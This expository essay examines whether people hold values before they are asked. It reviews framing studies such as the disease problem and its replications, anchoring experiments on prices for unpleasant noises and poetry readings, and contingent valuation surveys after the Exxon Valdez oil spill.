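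- Counting lives saved, the sure program is worth √200, or about 14.1, and the gamble is worth a third of √600, or about 8.2. The sure program is better.
- Counting deaths, the sure program costs √400, or 20, and the gamble costs two-thirds of √600, or about 16.3. The gamble is less bad.

If the value curve flattens as gains and losses grow, then whatever its exact shape, people avoid risk when they see gains and accept it when they see losses. The theory also holds that losses hurt more than equal gains please, but this isn't needed here, since doubling how bad both options seem would still leave the gamble ahead.

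According to Tversky and Kahneman, the reference point in everyday life is usually a state the person has adapted to, but sometimes it comes from social norms and expectations or from what the person hopes to achieve. Labels can change it even for ordinary purchases. When shops were going to charge more for paying by card, the credit-card industry asked them to call the difference a cash discount rather than a card surcharge, because customers mind losing a discount less than paying a surcharge.

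Another of their problems shows what happens when a settled preference does lie behind the answers. They asked 150 people to make two choices together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25 percent chance to gain $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75 percent chance to lose $1,000

Most people (73 percent) took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. Only 3 percent took the opposite pair, which gives a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, $10 better in either case. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 people the combined totals, all 86 chose the better pair. People evidently preferred more money to less but could not see how to apply that preference in the original format. Seeing both versions of the disease problem does not help people in the same way. Tversky and Kahneman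 say it is not obvious which of the two preferences a person should abandon.

### The size of the effect in later studies

The effect has been replicated, though at a smaller size. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), gave the problem to 6,271 people in 36 samples from several countries, leaving out the word "Asian" and naming each participant's own country. The standardized effect size was 0.60 (99 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.67), compared with 1.13 in the original. If the two programs were about equally popular overall, this means a gap of about 29 percentage points between the two wordings, instead of 50. The effect varied no more between samples than chance would produce, and it was about the same online as in a laboratory.

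The Covid-19 pandemic prompted more replications. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2021 study by Otterbring and colleagues that found the effect for both real and hypothetical diseases. In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Brian Gaines (2025) compared 11 other estimates from 2020. None was as large as the original, but most were at least as large as that of Klein and colleagues. Gaines found a smaller effect in his own survey, which asked 1,000 Americans to imagine setting their state's pandemic policy. The sure option was only about 5 percentage points more popular when he described it in lives saved, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

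### Does "200" mean exactly 200?

The two wordings might not describe the same results. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, points out that people often use a number to mean at least that number, and that "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 open. Saving at least 200 people is better than letting at least 400 die. Someone who reads the numbers this way can sensibly choose the sure program in the lives-saved version and the gamble in the lives-lost version.

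In an experiment published in 2014, Mandel gave people a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region and then asked how they had interpreted the number in the sure option. Sixty-four percent said it meant "at least" that many, 30 percent said "exactly" and 6 percent said "at most". Whether the options were worded as lives saved or lives lost affected choices only among those who had read the number as "at least". When Mandel spelled out the sure option in full, so that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not, or 400 would die and 200 would not, the share who read it as "at least" fell to 24 percent. When he spelled out both options, the wording no longer affected choices.

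In another experiment, Mandel tested a simpler fix by putting the word "exactly" before the numbers. With the original wording, 58 percent chose the sure option when it was described as saving lives and 26 percent when it was described as people dying. With "exactly", the figures were 59 and 43 percent. The gap was half as large, but with only about 38 people in each group, the reduction was not statistically significant. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) defended the original finding in *Exactly*, repeating the procedure with about 98 people in each group and still finding a strong framing effect. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had also been using "exactly" in a yearly class exercise. Among 250 students over two years, 63 percent chose the sure option when it was described as saving 200 lives and 25 percent when it was described as letting 400 people die.

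Simonsohn's 38-point gap is hard to explain by people reading "exactly 200" as "at least 200". Mandel's result with the fully spelled-out options is less decisive than it looks, because those options mention both the survivors and the dead. This removes the ambiguity, but it also means the wording no longer favors a single reference point, so Tversky and Kahneman's account would also predict a weaker effect. And since Mandel asked people what the numbers meant after presenting the problem, some may have interpreted them to fit the choice they had made.

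His objection still matters for measuring values. Some participants were probably judging different offers, as Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick warned can happen, so their answers aren't evidence that they lacked a prior valuation. Context can also change how people interpret the wording. When Mandel told people that only 200 doses of vaccine were available, 71 percent took "200 saved" to mean at most 200. In an earlier study he cites, the same explanation made the framing effect disappear.

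### When it is reasonable to follow the frame

Even if two descriptions are logically equivalent, a speaker's choice between them can be informative. Leong (2020), in *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*, gives the example of a cup filled halfway. People are more likely to call it "half-empty" if it was full before, and listeners who hear "half-empty" are more likely to infer that it was full. Similarly, an official who talks about lives saved might be hinting that 600 deaths are expected.

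Leong tested whether people stop drawing such inferences when the choice of words carries no information. In one study, 439 students imagined recruiting for a basketball team and rated a player described as having either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. They rated him as more valuable when they read "made 40%", and it made no difference whether they were told that a fellow recruiter had chosen the phrase or that a computer had picked it at random. In another study, 73 pairs of students played a game in which one described a cup as partly full or partly empty and the other guessed whether it was fuller than a hidden cup. When both earned points for a correct guess, the guessers were right 77.6 percent of the time. When the describers earned points for wrong guesses, the guessers no longer responded systematically to the description. So people can learn to disregard a frame, but telling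 them that it is arbitrary may not be enough.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects on different grounds. In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon would rather obey the goddess Artemis than fail his fleet, and would rather fail his fleet than murder his daughter. He knows that obeying Artemis means killing his daughter, but each description draws his attention to a real reason. Bermúdez thinks that someone trying to do justice to a complicated choice can rationally value the same act differently under the two descriptions. He does not extend this defense to the disease problem, where people usually don't notice that the descriptions are equivalent. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, argues that it may cover many of the classic experiments too. One could say, for example, that "saved" draws attention to the 200 people whom the gamble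 would put at risk, and "die" to the 400 whom the sure program would leave to die.

Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, challenge description invariance as a standard of rationality because it presupposes that people have complete preferences. If someone has never decided how saving 200 people for certain compares with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, they have no ranking for the wording to distort. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, likewise see nothing irrational in constructing a preference if people do it reasonably, which can include learning from how someone presents the options.

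These arguments may show that people aren't being irrational, but they don't show that people had a valuation before they were asked. If people reasonably infer what is normal from the question, their answers partly reflect the view of whoever wrote it. A researcher who writes such a question to learn what the public values will therefore partly measure the researcher's own assumptions.

### Outcomes with no usual level

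This problem is probably worse for unprecedented outcomes, although that is an inference from the experiments above, none of which tested it directly. People usually have a baseline for a familiar outcome. Someone who buys coffee every morning knows what it normally costs and can compare any description of a new price with that. A new kind of outcome has no usual level, so whoever describes it has to supply one, often without noticing.

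For the letter written in a dead woman's voice, one form could ask the annotator how much of her voice it captures, and another how much it gets wrong. A letter that sounds mostly like her may seem to be a gain compared with silence, which is all her son could otherwise expect, but it falls short of the letters she really wrote. There is no customary baseline for such a letter. The form's wording could shift which baseline the annotator uses, and so could rewording the prompt or adding a label that says an AI wrote the letter.

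If this is right, wording should have less effect on people who know what is normal. *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (2017), by Leong, McKenzie, Sher and Müller-Trede, provides the best evidence. It compared people with different levels of basketball knowledge. Those who knew more showed a smaller framing effect for basketball but not for a medical question, so they were not just less affected by wording in general. However, the researchers measured this knowledge rather than assigning it at random, and the questions did not involve a choice between a sure thing and a gamble.

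Gaines suggests that familiarity could also explain his small effect, since by late 2020 Americans had spent months hearing about trade-offs between deaths and restrictions. His other results make this doubtful. Among the 134 respondents who said that a friend, relative or co-worker had died of Covid-19, the gap between the two wordings was about 20 points, compared with about 6 points among the 353 who said they knew no one who had died. The larger gap was not statistically significant, but familiarity should have made the gap smaller among those who knew someone who had died. He had also changed the lives-saved wording to mention "those 600 people" again, which made it easier to see that the two options had the same expected result.

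Tversky and Kahneman cite a study of several hundred clinic patients who made hypothetical choices between drugs for headaches, high blood pressure and chest pain. Most avoided risk when the outcomes were improvements, such as less pain, and took risks when the outcomes were setbacks, such as more pain. Patients who had the condition in question did not differ significantly from those who did not. Having an illness may therefore not change how people treat gains and losses once they have a baseline. This is compatible with the basketball result, where knowing what counts as a good shooting record seems to have helped.

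Knowing that the wording matters may also help less when the subject is new. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) had people read a report that girls and boys do equally well at math, then asked which were naturally more skilled. Some read that girls do as well as boys, which treats boys as the standard, and others read the reverse. Among people who did not mention these sentences as an influence on their answer, 77 percent picked boys when boys were the standard and 35 percent when girls were. Among those who did mention them, the figures were 51 and 29 percent. But when the sentences compared groups with no stereotype about math, such as people from Montana and Wyoming, recognizing their influence no longer reduced the effect. The study tested judgments of fact rather than value, but an annotator facing a new kind of letter could be in a similar position,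 aware that the form is influencing their answer but with no view of their own to set against it.

A more direct test would teach only some people what is usual for a new kind of outcome, then give each person one of two equivalent descriptions of such an outcome. If the wording matters because people lack a baseline, it should matter less to those who were taught one.

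## Putting a price on an unfamiliar noise

A number in a question can give people a starting point, much as the wording did in the disease problem. Psychologists call the number an anchor if it pulls people's answers towards it. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on. People then estimated the true percentage, and their estimates were higher when the wheel had landed on a higher number.

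Those people were guessing at a fact they didn't know. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec ran experiments to test whether an anchor also changes the price people put on an experience they have just had.

### Ten cents or fifty

The experiment used a high-pitched scream played over headphones, because people could sample it in full but had never bought or sold it. The 132 participants, mostly undergraduates and business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, each heard it for 30 seconds. One group was then asked whether, hypothetically, they would listen to it again if paid 10 cents. A second group was asked the same question about 50 cents, and a third group was not asked.

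Everyone then stated the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 and 60 seconds, repeating the set of three durations three times. The computer used a payment scheme designed by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. It drew a price between 5 cents and $1, with low prices more likely, and students heard the sound and received that price only if it was higher than the minimum they had stated. All three groups saw the same chart of possible prices, so they had the same information about what they might earn.

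| First question | Average payment demanded | Sounds heard, out of nine | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you listen again for 10 cents? | 39.8 cents | 4.5 | $2.16 |
| None | 43.9 cents | 4.1 | $2.06 |
| Would you listen again for 50 cents? | 59.6 cents | 2.8 | $1.53 |

The students who had considered 50 cents asked for one and a half times as much as those who had considered 10 cents, and they earned less because more of their prices were too high to be accepted. In every group, prices rose sensibly with the length of the sound. On average, students wanted 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute. Prices fell somewhat after the first round, but the gap between the groups did not narrow over the nine trials.

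A student might have taken the 50 cents as a hint, perhaps that the sound carried some small risk to their hearing. Ariely and his colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 90 students, using three digits of each student's Social Security number as the anchor, so that 678 became $6.78. They also made the sounds ten times longer and the payments ten times larger. Students with numbers above the median demanded $5.76 on average, while those with numbers below it demanded $3.55.

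The order of the sounds also mattered. Some students priced the shortest sound first and others the longest. The second sound was 300 seconds long for both groups, but those who had started with the shortest wanted $5.56 and those who had started with the longest wanted $3.65. Each group had adjusted sensibly from its own first answer.

### Two consistent people

Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. The overall level of a person's prices is arbitrary, but the prices fit together. Here are two imaginary students whose average prices match those of the 10-cent and 50-cent groups:

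| Length of sound | Student first asked about 10 cents | Student first asked about 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 24 cents | 36 cents |
| 30 seconds | 40 cents | 60 cents |
| 60 seconds | 56 cents | 84 cents |

Both students charge more for longer sounds, and both charge two and a third times as much for a minute as for 10 seconds. If they remember their prices, each will give the same answers when asked again and will choose consistently between any two offers. Neither column contains any sign that the student would have given the other set of prices after a different first question.

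One can write each price as k × f(t), where f(t) describes how much worse a sound gets as its length t increases, and k is a personal level that the anchor helps to set. When one person's price for 60 seconds is divided by their price for 10 seconds, k cancels out, leaving f(60)/f(10). Checking whether one person's prices are consistent therefore tests f but not k. In the experiment, these ratios did not differ significantly between the three groups. Researchers could detect the anchor's arbitrary effect on k only because they had randomly assigned people different anchors.

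The same could happen with ratings. An annotator who reads a hundred letters written in the voices of dead people might give the first one a 5 for no good reason, then rate the others sensibly by comparison. Their ratings would look like those of someone who knew all along what such letters were worth.

Ariely and his colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might be sure that a bottle of wine is worth at least $5 to them and at most $30. They would easily decide to buy it at $3 or refuse it at $40. At $25, their existing beliefs don't settle the decision, but they have to make one, and it becomes a precedent. If they agree to pay $25 for this bottle, they can hardly offer $20 for a better one. On this account, people do have a valuation before they are asked, but it is too vague to give a single price.

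An experiment with 44 students and three different unpleasant noises supports the idea that the first sum people consider sets a precedent for later prices. Before pricing the noises, half of the students considered 10 cents for the first, 50 for the second and 90 for the third, and the other half considered the same sums in reverse order. For the third noise, those who had started with 10 cents and just considered 90 demanded 45 cents, while those who had started with 90 and just considered 10 demanded 63. If the latest sum had mattered most, the first group would have demanded more.

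Their yes-or-no answers also changed. At the first noise, 55 percent were willing to listen again for 10 cents and 73 percent for 90 cents, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small sample. At the third, the figures were 41 and 82 percent. Participants responded strongly to the ninefold difference in pay only after they had named some prices, whereas people with a firm price in mind should have done so from the start.

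### What the anchor did not change

The students whose anchors came from their Social Security numbers also ranked the sound against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds, having a blood test or dropping an ice cream. Those with high numbers demanded more money but did not rank the sound as more annoying. As in the study of causes of death, people seem to have had an ordering that the researchers' number did not change, but no fixed rate for converting it into dollars.

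After the experiment with three noises, students chose between half a minute of the sound and half a minute with a finger in a tightened vise. Of those who had started with the low anchor, 72 percent chose the sound, compared with 64 percent of those who had started with the high one. That difference was not significant either, though 44 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Ariely and his colleagues found that anchors can also affect trades that don't involve money, so asking people to trade one experience for another doesn't solve the problem. At Berkeley, 59 people tasted a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar and heard the noise. Half considered whether they would rather drink a medium-sized cup or hear the noise for one minute, and the rest considered the same choice with three minutes of noise. They then chose between various amounts of the drink and various lengths of noise.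 The first group would endure an average of 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink, and the second group 162 seconds. Both would endure more noise to avoid a larger drink. An anchor can therefore distort how much of one bad experience people will accept to avoid another, even if it doesn't change which everyday annoyances they think are worse.

### Would you pay to hear this poem, or should someone pay you?

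People might know whether they want an experience even if they have no price in mind for it. In Mark Twain's novel, Tom Sawyer gets his friends to pay him for the chance to whitewash a fence, a chore he had expected them to mock him for doing. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tried something similar with poetry in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (2005).

In one experiment, 146 Berkeley students heard that Ariely, their professor, would give a 15-minute reading from Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass*. Half were asked whether they would pay $2 to attend, and 3 percent said yes. The others were asked whether they would attend if he paid them $2, and 59 percent said yes. All the students then learned that the reading was free and that they could ask for an email with the time and place. Of those first asked about paying, 35 percent wanted to come, compared with 8 percent of those first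 asked about being paid.

The first question could have worked as a hint, since people are seldom paid to attend something enjoyable. In a later version at MIT, Ariely read aloud for a minute first, so that students could judge for themselves. Students saw both questions on the form and answered one, depending on whether the last digit of their Social Security number was odd or even, so they could see that chance alone had decided which. Even so, 49 percent of the 35 students who considered paying would have attended for free, compared with 9 percent of the 46 who considered being paid.

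The average valuations were less dramatic, since both groups at MIT put a negative value on the reading. Those who had considered being paid wanted $4.46 to attend, and those who had considered paying wanted $1.13. Most students did not want to hear the poetry whichever form they received, and the question changed the minds of those who were close to indifferent. Ariely and colleagues deliberately chose an ambiguous experience and accept that some experiences are plainly good or bad. If an outcome is both attractive and disturbing, as the letter from the dead woman may be, the sign of its value could be as unsettled as the size.

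### Attempts to repeat the results

Anchoring has replicated less well for prices than for factual guesses, where it is among the more reliable results in psychology. The project that repeated the disease problem in 36 samples found a stronger anchoring effect on factual guesses than the original research had.

Ariely and his colleagues had also sold ordinary goods to 55 business students, using the last two digits of their Social Security numbers as anchors. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Across six products, the top fifth offered between 2.2 and 3.5 times as much as the bottom fifth. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis tried this at the University of California, Los Angeles, with random numbers from a spreadsheet, and reported the results in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP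 and WTA Experiments* (2012). When 79 students set selling prices for six similar products, the ratio was between 1.1 and 1.4 for five of them, and the effect was large only for the sixth, a financial calculator. When 78 students set buying prices, the correlations between anchor and price were all close to zero. Among 108 students who priced simple lotteries, no correlation was higher than 0.082. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that anchoring is real but small, and that it disappears for things people know well, including lotteries.

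In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) played the original sound to 116 students in Bologna, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Students who had considered 10 euro cents demanded 19.6 cents on average, and those who had considered 50 demanded 25.2. This difference of 29 percent was about half the size of the original one and could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.25). The difference also depended on capping every answer at 101 cents, as the original researchers had done. Without the cap, the two averages were 27.9 and 27.8 cents.

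Uri Simonsohn and his colleagues disputed that this was a failed replication (Uri, Joe and Leif 2013, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*). Nearly half of the Bologna prices were 10 cents or less. Prices that low have little room to fall, and people round them to the nearest 5 cents, which can hide even a large percentage effect. The confidence interval for the difference between the two groups ran from about −4 to +15 cents. The upper end would be a 78 percent increase, more than the 50 percent in the original study, but the interval excludes the original difference of 20 cents. Maniadis and colleagues themselves warned against drawing firm conclusions from one small experiment, and theirs does not seem able to distinguish a large proportional effect from none.

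Evidence from other laboratories matters more than usual here. The data from the original experiment with 10-cent and 50-cent anchors are lost, so nobody can reanalyze them. Journals have also retracted two papers on other subjects that Ariely co-wrote, a 2002 paper on deadlines and a 2012 paper on dishonesty (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*). *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2026) presented evidence of fraud in the deadlines study. In *An Update* (2026), Ariely acknowledged serious anomalies in that study's data and wrote that his surviving records could not explain them. Simonsohn's group had earlier tested the 2003 anchoring results for selective reporting and found no sign of it, but that test relies on the data being genuine.

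A larger experiment found no significant effect. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) had 316 people in Amsterdam roll a ten-sided die twice to get a price between €0 and €9.90, then asked whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price. People with high rolls then demanded an average of €6.07 for the wine, and people with low rolls €5.79.

Ioannidis and colleagues then pooled 19 studies that had used real payments. Anchors had a sizable effect when people could have taken them for information about the good, and the effect was stronger for unfamiliar goods. When the anchor was obviously random, the effect vanished, with high-anchor groups giving valuations between 4 percent lower and 5 percent higher than low-anchor groups. The researchers conclude that anchors change valuations because people mistake them for clues to what a good is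 worth, not because the numbers stick in people's minds.

This conclusion rests on few studies. All the results with obviously random anchors come from the Amsterdam experiment and those of Fudenberg and his colleagues, and the only "unfamiliar" good among them is the simple lottery, which Fudenberg's group had called familiar. Nobody in the pooled studies priced a strange noise after rolling a die. Ioannidis and his colleagues also count Social Security numbers as questionable anchors, because some people think they carry information. But such anchors had a stronger effect than the openly informative ones, which is odd if the information in an anchor causes its effect.

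Suppose they are right anyway. Someone who sees a price for wine learns something useful, because there is no reason to pay more for a bottle than a shop would charge. A student who has just heard a noise learns nothing similar, because nobody sells the noise elsewhere and 50 cents on a screen is no guide to how unpleasant it was. If the student still treats the number as a clue to how much to demand, they probably had no definite price of their own. The newer evidence therefore weakens the claim that any arbitrary number can shift people's prices, and much of the case that people lack definite prices for ordinary goods. It does less to show that people have prices for unfamiliar experiences.

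### Does a constructed value last?

Hoeffler and Ariely found that most students who kept choosing between noises became more consistent with their own final ratings. The pricing experiments suggest caution about that result, because people can become consistent around different levels. Students priced the scream nine times, and heard it again whenever the drawn price was high enough, yet those who had started from 50 cents still demanded more at the end. If they were discovering a price they already had, as Plott's hypothesis implies, the groups' prices should have moved closer together.

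Plott would expect a market to help, so Ariely and his colleagues had 53 students bid in groups of six to eight for the chance to be paid for hearing the noise. The three lowest bidders heard it, and each received the fourth-lowest bid. Students who had first considered 10 cents bid 24, 38 and 67 cents for the three durations, while those who had first considered $1 bid 47 cents, $1.32 and $2.11. Over nine rounds the bids grew more alike within seven of the eight groups, but bids in the two anchor conditions did not converge. The average payment for a sound was 8 cents in the 10-cent condition and 59 cents in the $1 condition.

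The wine traders in Amsterdam also moved towards the prices of those they traded with. After two rounds of trading, the typical distance between a trader's selling price and the average of their trading group fell from €2.06 to €1.64. Some of them may have been learning what the wine cost in shops. The bidders for noise had no shop price to learn, and everyone in their group had seen the same anchor, so their agreement was not evidence that they had found the right price.

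The noise experiment took only about 25 minutes, so it could not test whether its prices would have lasted a week. Work on a different kind of construction suggests that they might not have. While people make a decision, they tend to come to think better of whatever favors the option they are leaning towards. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), Dan Simon and colleagues found that these shifts faded afterwards. This gives some support to the view that people have stored values, since people who drift back must have something to return to, though it could be no more than an earlier answer.

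Prices may behave differently from such shifts because people can remember a number and repeat it. If they have forgotten the number, a new anchor may influence them. Asking the 10-cent and 50-cent groups to price the noise again after a month would show whether the gap between them had lasted. If it had closed, both groups might have returned to an older valuation, or both might have formed a new one in response to the same question.

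## Valuing oil spills and dead seabirds by survey

Since the 1960s, economists have used contingent valuation to try to value things that have no market price, such as the survival of seabirds on a distant coast. They survey people about a public good, such as a program to prevent oil spills, and ask what their household would pay for it. Often they ask respondents to vote for or against the program at a stated tax. The method gets its name because the answers are contingent on the program described in the survey. Most respondents have never considered what such a program is worth to them, yet their answers can be used in a legal claim for billions of dollars.

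### Why a court would want the number

The tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound on March 24, 1989, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Some of the damage could be calculated from market prices. A fishing crew's loss, for example, is roughly the catch it missed multiplied by the price of fish. But people who would never visit the Sound could also feel that they had lost something. Economists use the term passive-use value for the value people place on a thing's existence, whether or not they use it. They can estimate part of a river's value to anglers from how far the anglers travel to it, but people who merely care about a place do nothing comparable that economists can measure.

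American law came to count their loss anyway. In 1989 a federal court held that polluters could owe compensation for passive-use value (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003, *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*). It also rejected a rule that ranked contingent valuation last among the ways of assessing damage. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write regulations for measuring damage under it. Alaska was preparing to sue Exxon and needed a figure for this value, which economists knew no way to estimate except by asking people.

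### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Exxon hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute to examine the method. Their best-known experiment, reported in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), was a scope test of whether people would pay more to protect more birds. Three separate groups said what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds from dying in ponds of waste oil.

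The averages were about $80, $78 and $88. That is 4 cents a bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the third. William Desvousges had expected the survey to pass this simple test. A companion experiment, which compared a program against small oil spills with a program against all spills, gave similar results.

Exxon had an obvious interest in this outcome. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, writes that the company did not influence the choice of topics or how the studies were conducted. But Desvousges recalls that Exxon had circulated a list of topics it wanted studied, and he thanks its staff for guidance on all aspects of the research.

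The questionnaire may also have hidden the difference between the groups. Arrow, Solow and colleagues point out in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (1993) that it described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%". Respondents who thought in percentages might have considered either loss small. The result still troubled Arrow and colleagues, because although people may reasonably pay less for each extra bird, it is odd to pay a substantial sum for the first 2,000 and nothing more for the next 198,000.

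Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch had found the same insensitivity when one good was part of another, a pattern known as embedding. Toronto residents said they would pay almost as much to maintain fishing in the lakes of one small area of Ontario as in all the province's lakes. In another of their comparisons, people would pay about the same for better rescue equipment and personnel as for a disaster program that included them, according to a passage by the psychologist Jonathan Baron quoted in a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded in 1992 that respondents were buying moral satisfaction. People can feel as good about helping one lake as about helping them all, so the amount they would pay need not grow with the number of lakes.

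Later evidence suggests that moral satisfaction can't fully explain embedding. *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) reports 11 experiments whose results generally did not fit the idea that people pay for a warm glow or treat the question as a request for a donation. Bishop (2018) notes that embedding also occurs in real transactions and with private goods, where moral satisfaction is implausible. Gregory and colleagues had suggested a simpler explanation, that people had no well-defined dollar value for the lakes.

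The students who priced unpleasant noises charged more for longer ones, but each of them priced several durations and could compare. People in the bird survey each saw only one number of birds and had nothing to judge it against. Boyle thinks this is a stricter test than shoppers face, since they usually see the alternatives side by side. A flat response suggests that few people already had a price per bird that they could multiply, but without a comparison it doesn't show that they are indifferent to the number of birds.

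### Alaska's survey

The State of Alaska paid for a far more elaborate study. Carson and his team spent 18 months developing the questionnaire, using six focus groups and four pilot surveys with a total of 720 people. Professional interviewers then questioned 1,043 people from a random sample of American households, with a response rate of 75.2 percent. Each interview took about 40 minutes, and the interviewers spent nearly half of that time explaining the spill and the proposed remedy with maps, photographs and charts.

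Respondents heard that the spill had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, that it threatened no species with extinction, and that scientists expected the bird populations to recover in three to five years. Under the proposed program, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years to prevent another such spill. Each household would pay a one-time federal tax. The interviewer mentioned some reasons for voting no, such as having more important uses for the money, and then asked each respondent to vote at one of four prices. At $10, 67 percent voted for the program, compared with 52 percent at $30, 51 percent at $60 and 34 percent at $120.

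Where two designs seemed equally sound, Carson and colleagues chose the one likely to give the lower total. They showed no pictures of oiled birds and counted "not sure" as a no. They also multiplied the number of English-speaking households by the median value, about $30, rather than the higher average, which gave $2.8 billion. The lowest average consistent with the votes would have given $4.87 billion, and an average from a fitted curve $7.19 billion, so the choice of statistic alone could change the total by a factor of about two and a half.

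The survey described only one size of spill, so its evidence on scope is indirect. Respondents who expected the next spill to do more damage than the first would pay more, and those who doubted that the escort ships would fully work would pay less. We would expect this if respondents were really valuing the wildlife and beaches. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so some respondents may have expected worse spills because they already favored the program.

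The study's greatest strength is the stability of its results. Surveys in Dayton and Toledo at three times over a year gave statistically indistinguishable values, and a repeat of the national survey two years later gave almost the same result as the original. This stability rules out mere noise, but it doesn't show whether people had these values before they were asked, because a questionnaire that leads people to construct values in the same way each time would also give stable results.

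The published votes contain a more direct test. After the first vote, each respondent voted again, at a higher price if they had said yes and a lower one if they had not. If everyone who accepted a higher price would also have accepted a lower one, the shares willing to pay $30 and $60 were as follows:

| First price the respondent heard | Would pay $30 | Would pay $60 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 45% | not asked |
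| $30 | 52% | 26% |
| $60 | 60% | 51% |
| $120 | not asked | 46% |

People were randomly assigned a first price, so if each voted according to a fixed maximum, the figures within a column should be about equal. With roughly 260 people in each group, chance could explain the smaller differences, but not the gap between 26 and 51 percent. The first price may have acted as an anchor. Carson and colleagues offer another reason for such gaps. Someone who has voted for a program at $30 may suspect waste when the government asks for $60, and someone who has refused to pay $120 may suspect that the $60 version is worse. Either person could still have a firm value for the original program.

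Using only the first vote lowers the most cautious estimate of the average by less than $2, so the total depends little on the second vote. But this doesn't rule out anchoring in the first vote.

Alaska and the federal government settled with Exxon for $1 billion, on top of the more than $2 billion that the company spent on spill response and restoration. The Coast Guard introduced escorts much like those in the survey. One escort ship later pushed a tanker with faulty steering away from the rocks when the tanker was about 100 feet from them.

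### The panel's rules

Exxon sponsored a conference and a book critical of contingent valuation. NOAA appointed a panel of six to decide whether the method was reliable enough for its regulations. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates in economics, chaired the panel. The panel considered insensitivity to scope perhaps the most important internal argument against the method. It reasoned that since nobody can check passive-use values against market prices, the survey answers should at least be consistent.

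The panel nevertheless concluded that surveys could provide useful information on damages if they met strict guidelines. Among other things, researchers should:

- draw a random sample and keep refusals low
- interview people in person, or at least by telephone, and not by mail
- ask for a vote at a stated price to prevent a future accident
- test the questionnaire beforehand, and check whether the interviewer's presence affects answers
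- publish the exact wording and make the data available
- show, with separate samples, that the answers respond to the size of the damage.

Alaska's survey had already followed most of the recommended practices, but the panel criticized it for not checking well enough whether respondents had accepted its description of the Sound's recovery.

Arrow and colleagues preferred a vote because people sometimes vote on public spending but hardly ever have to name a price for a public good. An open question also lets people make a point by naming a huge sum they won't have to pay. Describing the payment as a tax may help too. *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* found that a psychological model of altruism explained what people said they would pay for environmental quality, except when the survey described the payment as a tax. This suggests that mentioning a tax makes the question feel less like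 an appeal for charity.

The panel's rules make surveys more careful and more uniform, but the question format still influences the answers. Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, found that people tended to favor better consumer goods when asked to name payments and cleaner air when asked to choose, the same kind of preference reversal seen with gamblers. An agency that asks people to vote instead of name a price may therefore change which projects they favor.

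Whether a survey asks what people would pay or what they would accept matters at least as much. In economic theory, the correct measure of damage already done is the compensation people would accept for it. The panel recommended asking what they would pay because it expected lower and more believable answers. Knetsch reports that the two amounts differ widely even when people trade real goods such as mugs, and that the gap persists when they value the same things repeatedly. Even a careful survey of what people would pay can therefore be a poor guide to the loss that the law is supposed to compensate.

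Surveys also tend to overstate what people will pay when the money is real. In one experiment that the panel describes, more people said they would contribute to keeping water in two Montana rivers than contributed when asked for cash, although those who contributed gave about as much as the others had promised. In a 2010 foreword to the bird study, Boyle cites a review of 28 studies that compared hypothetical with actual payments and found a median overstatement of 35 percent. An error of that size would be tolerable for many purposes, but it may not hold for oil spills, because researchers can make these comparisons only for goods they can sell or collect money for.

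### Hopeless, or the only evidence there is?

The economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman thought that a scope test was too weak. If people would pay $1 more to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000, the survey passes, but the answers are hardly more believable. In *Contingent Valuation*, they called for adding-up tests. One group values a first program, another values a second program assuming the first is already in place, and a third values both together. The first two amounts should add up to the third. They wrote in 1994 that they knew of no survey that had passed such tests.

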